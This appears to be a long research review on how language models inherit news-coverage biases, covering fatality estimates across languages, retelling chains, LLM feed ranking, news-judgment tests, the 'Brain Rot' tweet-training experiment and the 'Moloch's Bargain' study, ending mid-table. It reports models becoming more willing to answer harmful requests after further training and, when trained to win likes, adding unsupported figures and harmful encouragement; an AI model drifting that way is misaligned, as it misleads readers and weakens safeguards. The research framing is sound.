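Learning from stated figures protects a model only if it attaches each figure to the right event. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025), the researchers picked 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurdish targets from a database of armed conflicts. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people it had killed. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language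 of the people attacked.

The death tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. These percentages are relative to the average of the two languages' figures, so a toll of 100 in Arabic would correspond to about 71 in Hebrew. GPT-3.5 also denied that the strike had happened, or described a different event, 50 times in Hebrew but only 7 in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish.

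Steinert and Kazenwadel checked whether Arabic news exaggerates the deaths, which could explain GPT-3.5's higher tolls in Arabic. They searched the news database LexisNexis for Arabic reports from the day of each strike and the three days after it, and the death tolls in those reports matched the conflict database. GPT-3.5's Arabic answers gave much higher tolls than the reports. Its Hebrew answers were also too high, but closer to the truth. If GPT-3.5 had repeated the Arabic news accurately, its Arabic answers would have been better.

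Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model failed to connect an obscure strike with its own death toll and substituted a number from a famous one, or a running total for the whole conflict. Since attacks that kill more people get more coverage, the substituted number would usually be too high. For example, when answering in Turkish about Turkish air strikes, GPT-3.5 often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave in 2021, which the Kurdish militant group PKK had carried out and the Turkish press had covered heavily.

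This would be a clear case of uneven coverage producing wrong numbers, even though no newspaper printed a false one. But nobody examined GPT-3.5 or its training data, so the substitution is inferred from its answers. The news search was also incomplete, because LexisNexis has no Hebrew or Kurdish sources, and the Turkish search found a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes. The scarcity of death tolls in the Turkish results is consistent with the denials in Turkish, but a single language can't establish the link.

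A smaller test with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, found gaps in the same direction. GPT-4 gave fewer exact numbers and fewer wrong denials, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to guess. A model that can look up news reports while it answers might avoid the problem, but only for strikes reported in a language it searches.

### A direct test

None of these studies tests whether a model overestimates how common murder is because the news covers it so much. No published study seems to compare models' estimates for causes of death or crime rates with both the true figures and the amount of coverage.

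Research on models' cognitive biases has come close to testing whether models mistake what is written about for what is common, but has not done so. People judge an event as more likely when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested for it by putting a recent example of an outcome into the question and checking whether the model's estimate rose. That measures the influence of the question's wording rather than of the training text. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks four families of bias, but not the availability heuristic. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) benchmarks models' knowledge of real-world distributions, but accuracy scores alone can't show whether the errors depend on how much is written about a topic.

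*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a full comparison, looking at patients' race. It counted racial terms near the names of 18 diseases in a large public corpus, then compared the counts with the race of real patients and of patients in case descriptions written by GPT-4. Terms for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms, although Black people are 12% of the American population. Reporting bias may explain part of the gap, since writers often leave out a patient's race when the patient is white. Some of the matches may also refer to the color black.

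The results were mixed on whether GPT-4's output followed the text. Black patients with high blood pressure were slightly overrepresented in the corpus and hugely overrepresented in GPT-4's cases. But GPT-4 also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, who were underrepresented in the corpus. Hansen and colleagues used a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published, and they asked GPT-4 for typical patients rather than rates. Still, the tuberculosis result is a reason not to assume that a topic's frequency in text predicts its frequency in output.

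A direct test would put the same causes of death, with their true numbers, their coverage and the model's estimates, into one regression:

$$\log e_i = a + b \log t_i + g \log c_i + u_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the model's estimate of the yearly deaths from cause $i$, $t_i$ is the true number, $c_i$ is the number of articles about it, and $u_i$ is the remaining error. A perfectly accurate model would have $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $g = 0$. If $b$ is below 1 and $g$ is 0, the model exaggerates rare causes relative to common ones regardless of coverage, as the Oregon students did in 1978. A positive $g$ means that, among causes that kill the same number of people, the model gives higher estimates for those with more coverage.

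Even a small $g$ could matter. In Our World in Data's figures, homicide got about 450 times as many *New York Times* articles per death as heart disease. If two causes kill the same number of people but one gets 450 times the coverage, a $g$ of 0.1 would make the model's estimate for that cause 1.8 times as high as its estimate for the other ($450^{0.1}$). A $g$ of 1 would make it 450 times as high.

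Our World in Data's 15 causes are too few to estimate this well. Friedman's survey used 100 risks and already has data on deaths, newspaper mentions and people's judgments for them, so researchers would only need to add the models' answers. They could also check whether models' or people's answers are more skewed toward what the news covers. For crime, surveys of victims would be a better standard than police records, which miss unreported crimes.

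The result would depend heavily on the choice of questions. A current model can probably recite the national totals, because many pages repeat them, so testing only those would give a $g$ near 0. The air-strike study suggests asking for figures that appear on few pages, such as deaths by cause in a single county, with web search turned off. Researchers should also test the same model before and after post-training, since a tendency to hedge could hide an effect or look like one. With an open model, they could count articles in the training corpus instead of using newspapers as a proxy.

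A positive $g$ still wouldn't prove that coverage caused the errors. Dramatic causes of death appear in more news stories, but also in more novels and film plots, and a model could have learned from those. To separate the two, researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on extra murder reports that contain no statistics, and another copy on equally many reports about something else. If only the first copy's estimates of murder went up, the murder reports would be the cause.

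## Which stories models select and pass on

Choosing stories is a different task from estimating how common things are. A model that can correctly report that heart disease kills far more people than murder may still put a murder story first in a morning digest. Platforms now use models to choose stories. By November 2025, X was ranking both of its feeds with its own model, Grok, according to *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026).

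Researchers study this selection by asking a model to retell a text and checking which details remain, or by giving it a list of posts or news items and asking it to pick a few.

### Retelling a story in a chain

In a transmission chain, each retelling becomes the input for the next, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists have long used chains of people to find out which kinds of detail survive, because repetition makes small preferences easier to see. Suppose each retelling keeps a negative detail 90% of the time and a positive one 80% of the time. After ten retellings, the negative detail has a 35% chance of surviving and the positive one has an 11% chance.

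Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT the texts from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each text, then repeated the request on its output, for three steps in all. They ran five chains per experiment and counted the details that remained. The differences below are in percentage points.

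| ChatGPT kept more | ChatGPT kept less | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threats (a running shoe can sprain your ankle) | Other negative or neutral details | 52 |
| Social details (a student's affair with a professor) | Nonsocial details (the student oversleeping) | 32 |
| Negative details (sitting near a man with a nasty cold) | Positive details (a move to business class) | 12 |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |

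People favored the same kinds of detail in the original experiments. One story also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the experiments used only one text, and running five chains on it can't show whether another text would give the same result. The text about running shoes presented its statements as help for a friend who wanted to buy them, so it made sense to keep the warning about ankles. A theft may survive because it matters more to the plot than a better seat does. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of human chains, describes a cleaner design in which two versions of a story differ in a single detail. In its story about a hospital outbreak, for example, only one version blames contaminated feces.

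Most of the loss happened in ChatGPT's first summary, so a single summary is enough to produce the bias. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern when ChatGPT retold 116 short stories three times each. Readers' ratings of the stories' emotions hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't making stories gloomier in general. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a sad story can stay equally sad while a mixed story loses more of its pleasant details.

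### A hundred steps between AI systems

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, they asked the model to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. They then asked it to share the result with a human reader. They ran 100 chains for each text.

One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Of the 26 details that Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked, about nine survived, and the text shrank to roughly 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Quotes, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few steps. A councilman's warning about cost overruns consisted largely of these kinds of detail, so its negativity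 probably didn't protect it.

Models also dropped differing views, and a text that presented three views on data privacy ended up with fewer than one of them on average. When four arguments about a policy shared a text, the ones that people find more persuasive kept 25% of their content and the weaker ones kept 14%. The gap was much smaller or absent when each argument was passed along its own chain, so what a model drops depends partly on what else the text contains. Models kept arguments for and against the policies about equally.

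To study emotions, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. Another model labeled the text at each stage with whichever of the five emotions described it best. The table gives the share of chains in which the label still matched the original emotion.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
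|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety did about as well as joy, so this experiment found no general advantage for negative emotions. The final rewriting often turned anger and anxiety into hope. Even the 94% for anger overstates how angry the texts remained, because the judge had to choose one of five emotions, with no "neutral" option. In a related test, the emotional intensity of the most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale.

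Disgust may have disappeared because of the particular post used. The judge rated the original disgusted post as more hopeful (1.36 out of 5) than the angry post (0.02) or the anxious one (0.23), so the model had more hopeful material to keep.

These results weaken the case that models generally favor negative content, but they don't overturn Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT had to choose between good and bad details within one story, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara ran each of the five emotional posts through its own chain. The two studies also used different models and requests. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't test threats or gossip, which had the largest advantages in the 2023 study. A proper replication would give current models the original stories along with many new ones.

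Abusive language fared worse than anger. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 starting texts, asking the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Toxicity, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1, quickly fell to nearly 0. The researchers summarized such drifts by fitting a line to the starting and final scores:

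$$x_{\text{end}} = a + s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text toward the same score, $a/(1-s)$, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is $1-s$. For example, with invented values of $a = 0.04$ and $s = 0.2$, a text that starts at 0.9 scores 0.22 after one chain and 0.084 after two, and further chains bring it closer to 0.05. Attractors were strongest when the models could write freely and weakest when they had to rephrase.

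### Choosing posts from real platforms

A model that removes insults when it rewrites a text may still choose insulting posts for a feed. Pagan and colleagues tested choice directly, using posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They showed a model 100 random posts and asked for the top ten, and repeated this 100 times for every combination of three models, three platforms and six instructions. The models were GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They saw only the first 200 characters of each post, without its author or number of likes. In total, they picked 54,000 posts out of 540,000 shown. (The abstract's "540,000 simulated top-10 selections" counts the posts shown.)

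A classifier sorted the posts by topic, and Pagan and colleagues measured bias by subtraction:

$$\Delta_i = p_{\text{picked},i} - p_{\text{pool},i}$$

Here $p_{\text{picked},i}$ is topic $i$'s share of the chosen posts and $p_{\text{pool},i}$ is its share of the posts on offer. The largest increase was +0.418, for "news and social concern" on X, when the instruction asked for posts that would provoke thought or debate. News made up 41.2% of the pool, so it must have made up about 83% of the picks, a representation ratio of 2. The largest decrease was −0.236, for "diaries and daily life" on X, when the instruction was only to rank the posts. It fell from 29.1% of the pool to about 5.5% of the picks, a ratio of 0.19.

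The instruction made an enormous difference. This table converts the results for X into shares of the picks, averaged over the three models.

| Kind of post requested | News and social concern | Diaries and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| (Share of the pool) | 41% | 29% |
| Controversial | 83% | 6% |
| Neutral ("Rank these posts") | 77% | 6% |
| Engaging | 69% | 13% |
| Informative | 60% | 9% |
| Interesting to a general audience | 37% | 20% |
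| Popular | 32% | 30% |

The neutral instruction produced nearly as much news as the request for controversy. But every version of the request ended by telling the model to rank the posts by relevance, without giving a reader or question to judge relevance against. A model could therefore reasonably rank public affairs above posts about a stranger's daily life.

When Pagan and colleagues asked three models for popular posts on X, the models picked a smaller share of news than the pool contained, although they differed a lot. Pagan and colleagues report the same drop on Bluesky and Reddit, but their figures show small increases there. These increases look small partly because news already made up most of the pool. On Reddit, its share was 81.5%, so it could rise by at most 18.5 points, and it rose by 15.3 with the neutral instruction.

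Pagan and colleagues' main finding is that all three models favored polarizing posts. This may largely repeat the finding about news, because the same type of classifier produced both the topic labels and the polarization scores, and the two measures were correlated. The last two columns show averages across the six instructions.

| Platform | News share of pool | Average polarization of pool | Rise in news share | Rise in polarization |
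|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Bluesky | 78% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reddit | 82% | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the polarization score mostly detects whether a post is about public affairs, a calm post about a budget vote would score high. Comparing news posts only with other news posts would show whether the models selected the more divisive ones more often.

The results for toxic posts are clearer, because a separate classifier measured toxicity. The pools had an average toxicity of about 0.13. The models' picks averaged about 0.22 when the prompt asked for engaging posts and about 0.04 when it asked for informative ones. Claude's and Gemini's picks changed much more with the instruction than GPT-4o Mini's. Averaged over all six instructions, the models neither favored nor avoided toxic posts. They seem to have learned that toxic posts draw reactions, much as an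 engagement-ranked feed does from its users' behavior.

The category "News and social concern" is far too broad to show whether models favor stories about murder over stories about heart disease, because it could include a massacre, a vaccine campaign and a change in the tax code.

### Which missing people get a story

Missing-person cases allow a more specific comparison with human editors, because American news media have a documented habit of giving missing white women more coverage than other missing people. *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) had eight models act as the assignment editor of a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. Each model had to choose a few of 20 invented cases for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender at random, so the same disappearance could involve a white man in one trial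 and a Black woman in another.

Seven of the eight models chose people labeled Black more often than people labeled white, and GPT-4o did so by about two to one. The eighth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two groups almost equally often. When Long and colleagues replaced the labels with names that suggest race, the gap mostly disappeared. It returned when they gave both names and labels.

Other choices matched the usual pattern of news coverage better. About 60% of the people chosen were female. But the models didn't favor cases with hints of foul play, such as a child's bicycle left on a familiar route, though a model that had absorbed the news media's interest in crime probably would have. The models also differed widely. Children made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices and 25% of o3-mini's.

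No human editors chose from these lists, so the models' choices are compared with what newspapers have printed. Still, copying past coverage doesn't easily explain the models' preference for people labeled Black. Long and colleagues think post-training is a more likely cause, because developers try to make models avoid racial bias and may have overcorrected. They also suggest that the models may have associated the labels with a greater risk of harm.

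The name of a news outlet can affect selection too. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of stories with the same content but different outlets' names. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets, and telling them to ignore the source mostly didn't work. The study didn't measure topics, but outlets cover different subjects, so a model that prefers national newspapers could leave a local paper's story about a school closure out of a news digest.

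### Calmer summaries of the same news

A study of AI features in web browsers provides evidence against the idea that models make news more upsetting. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets across the political spectrum. They summarized each article with the built-in summary features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, then used classifiers and language models to rate the articles and the 41,331 summaries.

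| Quality | Summaries that reduced it when the article had it | Summaries that added it when the article didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait or sensationalism | 86.6% | 0.2% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The pattern held for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets and for a wide range of political topics. The summaries were fairly accurate. The articles supported 83% of the summaries' sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest contained something the articles didn't confirm. Summaries reduced the slant of 41% of articles favorable to Republicans but only 23% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect how the articles expressed those views.

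The result for fear is the weakest. In a small check, the automated ratings of fear agreed with human ratings only 74% of the time. The two percentages also apply to different groups of articles, so the overall change depends on how many articles expressed fear. Fear fell overall in this collection, but at the same rates, summaries would add fear more often than they reduced it if fewer than about 36% of articles expressed fear.

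Xia and colleagues didn't compare the browsers' summaries with ones written by people. Any short, factual summary has less room for angry adjectives, so the calming effect may come from summarizing rather than from anything particular to language models.

These findings are compatible with those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who counted details rather than rating tone, because a summary can keep the fact that three people died and drop the word "horrific". They are also compatible with the over-selection of news on X, because the researchers, not the browsers, chose which articles to summarize. If half of the articles are about murder, half of the summaries will be too, however calm they are. A service that both chose and summarized stories could therefore show its readers a more skewed set of subjects in calmer language.

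### Corpus, post-training or instructions

Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a bias in a language model "can only be a product of its training material", meaning human writing that already favors threats and gossip. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, conversely takes the models' biases as a sign that the same biases exist in human culture outside the laboratory.

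Neither inference rules out other explanations. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers before releasing it in 2022, so the preference for threats and gossip could have come from the raters. The request to shorten a story may also have led ChatGPT to keep whatever seemed most consequential.

Pagan and colleagues think the similarities between different companies' models probably come from shared patterns in the training data, and Khan and colleagues suggest much the same about preferences for outlets. But the similarities could also come from post-training, since the companies use similar methods, or from the instructions, which were the same for all the models in each experiment.

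Some comparisons show that post-training matters. Khan and colleagues tested two models built on the same pretrained version of Llama. They clearly preferred different sources, so post-training must have changed the preferences of at least one. Perez and colleagues compared two pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training seemed to strengthen the pull away from toxic language, but it hardly changed the toxicity score the texts drifted toward. The pretrained models already tended toward mild language, a tendency they probably learned from their corpora. Neither comparison involved choosing between topics.

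Instructions matter at least as much, since changing one sentence in them raised the share of news among the picks on X from 32% to 83%. The corpus may still contribute, because a model has to learn somewhere what a popular or controversial post looks like. Outsiders can't see the browsers' full instructions, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't identify the mechanism.

None of these selection studies varied the training text while keeping post-training and instructions the same, although other researchers have varied only the data in training experiments.

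## Training models on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues gave copies of the same model continual pretraining on different sets of real tweets. They then put every copy through the same short post-training, so that only the training text differed, and compared the copies' test scores. Their October 2026 revision adds a comparison between tweets and ordinary web text.

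The researchers defined junk in two ways. Viral junk was tweets under 30 tokens with more than 500 reactions, and its control set was tweets over 100 tokens that had not gone viral. Low-quality junk was tweets that a GPT model classified as sensational or superficial, such as conspiracy theories, clickbait and posts showing off a vacation, and its control set was tweets the model classified as accurate, thoughtful or educational.

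Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. Given the length limits, the junk set must have held more than 40,000 viral tweets and the control set fewer than 12,200 tweets. The researchers also mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions. Each model trained on its tweets three times and then on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. A baseline model trained on the Alpaca examples but no tweets.

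The table shows the results for viral junk with Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school questions, and the model had to reason step by step. In the word test, it had to pick out the most common words in a long text. GPT-4o judged how far the model complied with harmful requests, which gave the risk score. The personality scores come from a multiple-choice questionnaire.

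| Test | Baseline | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Word test | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| All long-text tests | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk score | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
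| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Replacing all the control tweets with junk lowered Llama's score by 15 points on the science questions and 31 on the word test. With 20% junk, every score was within a point of the score for control tweets alone.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table for the same model in the main text has the same results for the baseline and pure junk, but different ones for the control tweets and the mixtures. With 50% junk, Llama scored 94.1 in one table and 59.4 in the other on a test of keeping track of variables. With 20% junk, its risk score was 91.6 in the main text and 68.6 in the appendix. The researchers may have rerun these conditions with a different control set. Pure junk did a lot of damage in both tables, but whether a 20% share is harmless for safety depends on which table is right.

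Low-quality junk did less damage than viral junk. It lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7 and the overall long-text score from 93.8 to 86.2, and it hardly changed the risk score. When control tweets made up 20% of the mix, the loss on science questions disappeared. The low-quality definition is closer to subject matter than the viral one, although the GPT model also judged style and substance. The smaller effect is therefore weak evidence that sensational or trivial subjects weren't the main problem with the viral tweets.

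### Popularity or length?

Viral junk differs from its control set in both popularity and length. To separate the effects of the two, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on tweets chosen only by length (short or long) and on tweets chosen only by popularity (more than 500 reactions or none). The table shows how much each score changed when the researchers replaced the control tweets with junk.

| Junk and control tweets | Science questions | All long-text tests | Risk score |
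|---|---|---|---|
| Short vs. long | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular vs. ignored | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Short and popular vs. long and not viral | −17.6 | −19.5 | +11.2 |

Popularity alone reproduced almost all of the loss on science questions, while length had a much larger effect on safety than popularity did. The combined effect on the risk score is smaller than the effect of length alone because the control models differed, while the two junk models scored within a point of each other. Llama's risk score was 61.2 after training on long tweets and 77.6 after training on long tweets that hadn't gone viral.

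Brevity can't explain the effect of popularity, because tweets with more than 500 reactions were about 10% longer on average than tweets with no reactions. The popular tweets made up 2.84% of the tweets in the full collection and 2.86% of the tokens, while those with no reactions made up 42.7% of the tweets and 39.0% of the tokens.

But a model is trained only on a tweet's words, not its number of likes, so something in the text of popular tweets must have caused the damage. The cause may be tone, since viral junk was more negative than its control set (0.175 compared with 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1) and somewhat angrier. This fits the earlier finding that X's ranking promotes angry tweets. Popular tweets may also make less sense on their own, if people liked them for an attached picture or because of who wrote them. Xing and colleagues treat the differences in tone as possible explanations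 and didn't test them separately.

Duplicates may also have affected the results. About 14% of the control tweets for viral junk were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the viral tweets. Xing and colleagues argue that duplication can't explain the damage, because the control set had more of it. Their argument assumes that duplicates are harmful, but a set with many copies also contains less new text, so it might change the model less and make the control tweets look better than they are.

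### Compared with ordinary text

Comparing junk with its opposite makes the effect look larger than comparing it with typical text would. Xing and colleagues therefore also trained Llama on random tweets and on C4, a cleaned corpus made from Common Crawl, using the same number of tokens.

| Test | Baseline | Control tweets | C4 web text | Random tweets | Viral junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
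| All long-text tests | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Risk score | 61.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web text lowered Llama's score on the science questions by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop from viral junk. Much of that drop therefore came from continuing to train a finished model on raw text of any kind. Compared with web text, viral junk lowered the score by 9 points rather than 15.

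The results for random tweets support the view that popularity and length have separate effects. About half of the tweets in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer, but fewer than 3% had more than 500 reactions, so a random sample contains many short tweets and few popular ones. Random tweets lowered long-text and safety scores, where length matters a lot, more than web text did, and the difference was most of the one between viral junk and web text. On science questions, where popularity seems to matter more, random tweets did no more harm than web text.

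The effect of length on long-text tests is to be expected. In a tweet of under 30 tokens, everything that helps predict the next word is fewer than 30 tokens back, so training on such tweets doesn't teach a model to use text from further back.

### Skipping the reasoning

Many of the wrong answers on science questions contained no reasoning, although the models were instructed to think step by step. After training on viral tweets, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and GPT-4o-mini classified 75% of those answers as having no reasoning. After training on short tweets regardless of popularity, Llama got 402 wrong, and 30% of those answers had no reasoning.

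This suggests that junk partly changed how Llama answered rather than what it knew. Its scores also fell less when it answered without writing out any steps, from 46.2 with control tweets to 41.6 with viral junk. Guessing would get about 25% right on these multiple-choice questions. Junk removed about a fifth of the score above that level without written reasoning, and a third with it. Skipped steps can't fully explain the decline, because scores fell even when Llama wrote no steps.

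Xing and colleagues then had the damaged model revise its answers in response to criticism. When GPT-4o-mini criticized the answers, the damaged model made far fewer mistakes, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the baseline. When the damaged model criticized its own answers, it made more mistakes than before. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement doesn't prove that the damaged model could still solve the problems itself.

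### Dark traits and unsafe answers

Fortune (2025) reported that brain rot brought out a model's "darkest" traits, but control tweets raised Llama's psychopathy score about half as much as junk tweets did. The score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 with junk and to 39.7 with control tweets. Llama's narcissism score fell with control tweets and rose above the baseline only with pure junk.

The psychopathy result also seems specific to Llama 3 8B. Xing and colleagues trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family on viral junk. Two of them ended with psychopathy scores of 1.1 and 2.1, the latter down from 21.5 before the training. The third, a very small model, rose from 9.5 to 12.2. The experiment therefore doesn't show that popular tweets generally give models dark personalities.

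The baseline's risk score was already 61.4, which complicates the safety results. The Alpaca examples had probably weakened the safeguards that Meta built into Llama. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that further training on harmless Alpaca examples makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, and that the damage grows as the number of examples rises from 1,000 to 10,000 before leveling off. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), training on harmless math problems, sentiment labels and code also made two models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

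A rise in risk is therefore not unique to junk. Every version of Llama got the same Alpaca examples, so those examples can't explain why viral junk did more damage than control tweets. But the experiment measured the damage tweets did to a model whose safeguards were probably already weak, and a model with intact safeguards might respond differently.

### Other models and settings

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four main models. This table shows each model's scores with control tweets and then with viral junk.

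| Model | Science questions | All long-text tests | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 |

Training on junk made every model worse on all three measures, but the two larger Qwen models lost only about 4 points on the science questions, while Llama lost 15. Differences in the models' original training may explain this gap, but size doesn't, since Llama is the largest of the four.

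Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on viral junk. Its score on the same science questions, answered without written reasoning, fell by about 5 points, close to the 8B model's 6-point loss under the same condition. They report no control run for the 70B model, so some of the loss may have come from the extra training itself rather than the junk. All of these models are far behind current systems, and no independent team seems to have published a replication.

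The learning rate, a training setting that determines how much each piece of text changes the model, could matter more than the choice of tweets. At ten times the usual rate, even control tweets cut Llama's overall long-text score to 40.3, compared with 71.0 for viral junk at the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the score was 87.6 with viral junk and 91.9 with control tweets. The lower rate also made the model learn less from the tweets, so a developer who wants a model to absorb recent posts can't avoid the damage just by lowering the rate.

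The dataset was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern pretraining corpus, but the model trained on it last, with nothing else mixed in. In ordinary pretraining, books, manuals and encyclopedias would dilute the same tweets. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't simulate that mix. They calculate that social media and similar user-written text made up about 17% of the Pile, an older public corpus, but most of that text wasn't short viral tweets. Their result is more relevant to a company that updates an existing model with a batch of recent posts.

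### Incomplete recovery

Xing and colleagues call the damage persistent because further training only partly repaired it. They increased the Alpaca examples from 5,000 to about 50,000, and the larger set had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The table shows how far the damaged Llama remained from the baseline.

| Test | Gap before extra training | Smallest gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 20.0 | 17.3 |
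| All long-text tests | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk score | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Training on control tweets after the junk tweets helped less than training on extra Alpaca examples, but neither remedy is very strong. Control tweets lower the scores of an undamaged model, so they are an odd choice for repairing a damaged one. Alpaca examples can weaken safety and don't specifically teach a model to reason through science problems. A commercial developer would use much more varied post-training, with examples of careful reasoning and of refusing harmful requests. The damage persisted after some simple repairs, but the experiment doesn't show that it is permanent.

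### No measure of topics

The experiment doesn't show whether models inherit topic selection bias. Xing and colleagues didn't sort the tweets by subject, so the viral tweets may have contained either more crime and celebrity news than the control tweets or less. They also acknowledge that their definitions of junk can't isolate the effects of particular kinds of content, such as misinformation. One of the few clues about subject matter is that the control set for low-quality junk included a lot of long political commentary, which made it more negative on average than the junk.

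The tests didn't measure topic bias either. They didn't require Llama to estimate how many people die of heart disease or to pick stories for a morning digest. How much a model focuses on murder could change independently of how well it reasons or answers science questions.

To test this, researchers could adapt the experiment by training one copy of a model on popular tweets and another on ignored tweets with the same mix of subjects and lengths. The difference between the copies would show the effect of popularity separately from topic. To isolate the effect of topic, they could repeat the earlier proposed test with extra murder reports, using equally popular tweets instead, and check which stories each copy picks.

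### Training a model to win likes

The brain rot experiment trained models to predict popular tweets but didn't reward them for writing popular ones. A developer can also train a model to write popular posts, by having it write several and training it on those an audience prefers. Like other post-training, this changes the model factor $m$ in the first section's formula, not the corpus factor $c$. It could produce habits that weren't common in the training text, if posts with those habits get more likes.

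In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this approach with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write posts that would get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands in the paper's title for a race to the bottom, a competition that leaves everyone worse off. Language Log's *"Moloch's Bargain?"* traces this use of the name to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

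GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by taking on a character from a short biography, reading two posts and choosing the one the character would prefer. El and Zou then trained the models on the chosen posts. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the characters thought of the posts. GPT-4o checked the results for falsehoods and for encouragement of harmful acts.

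This table gives the results of training with text feedback for social media posts. The winning percentages compare the trained model with the same model before this training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model | Comparisons won | Posts with unsupported numbers | Posts encouraging harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
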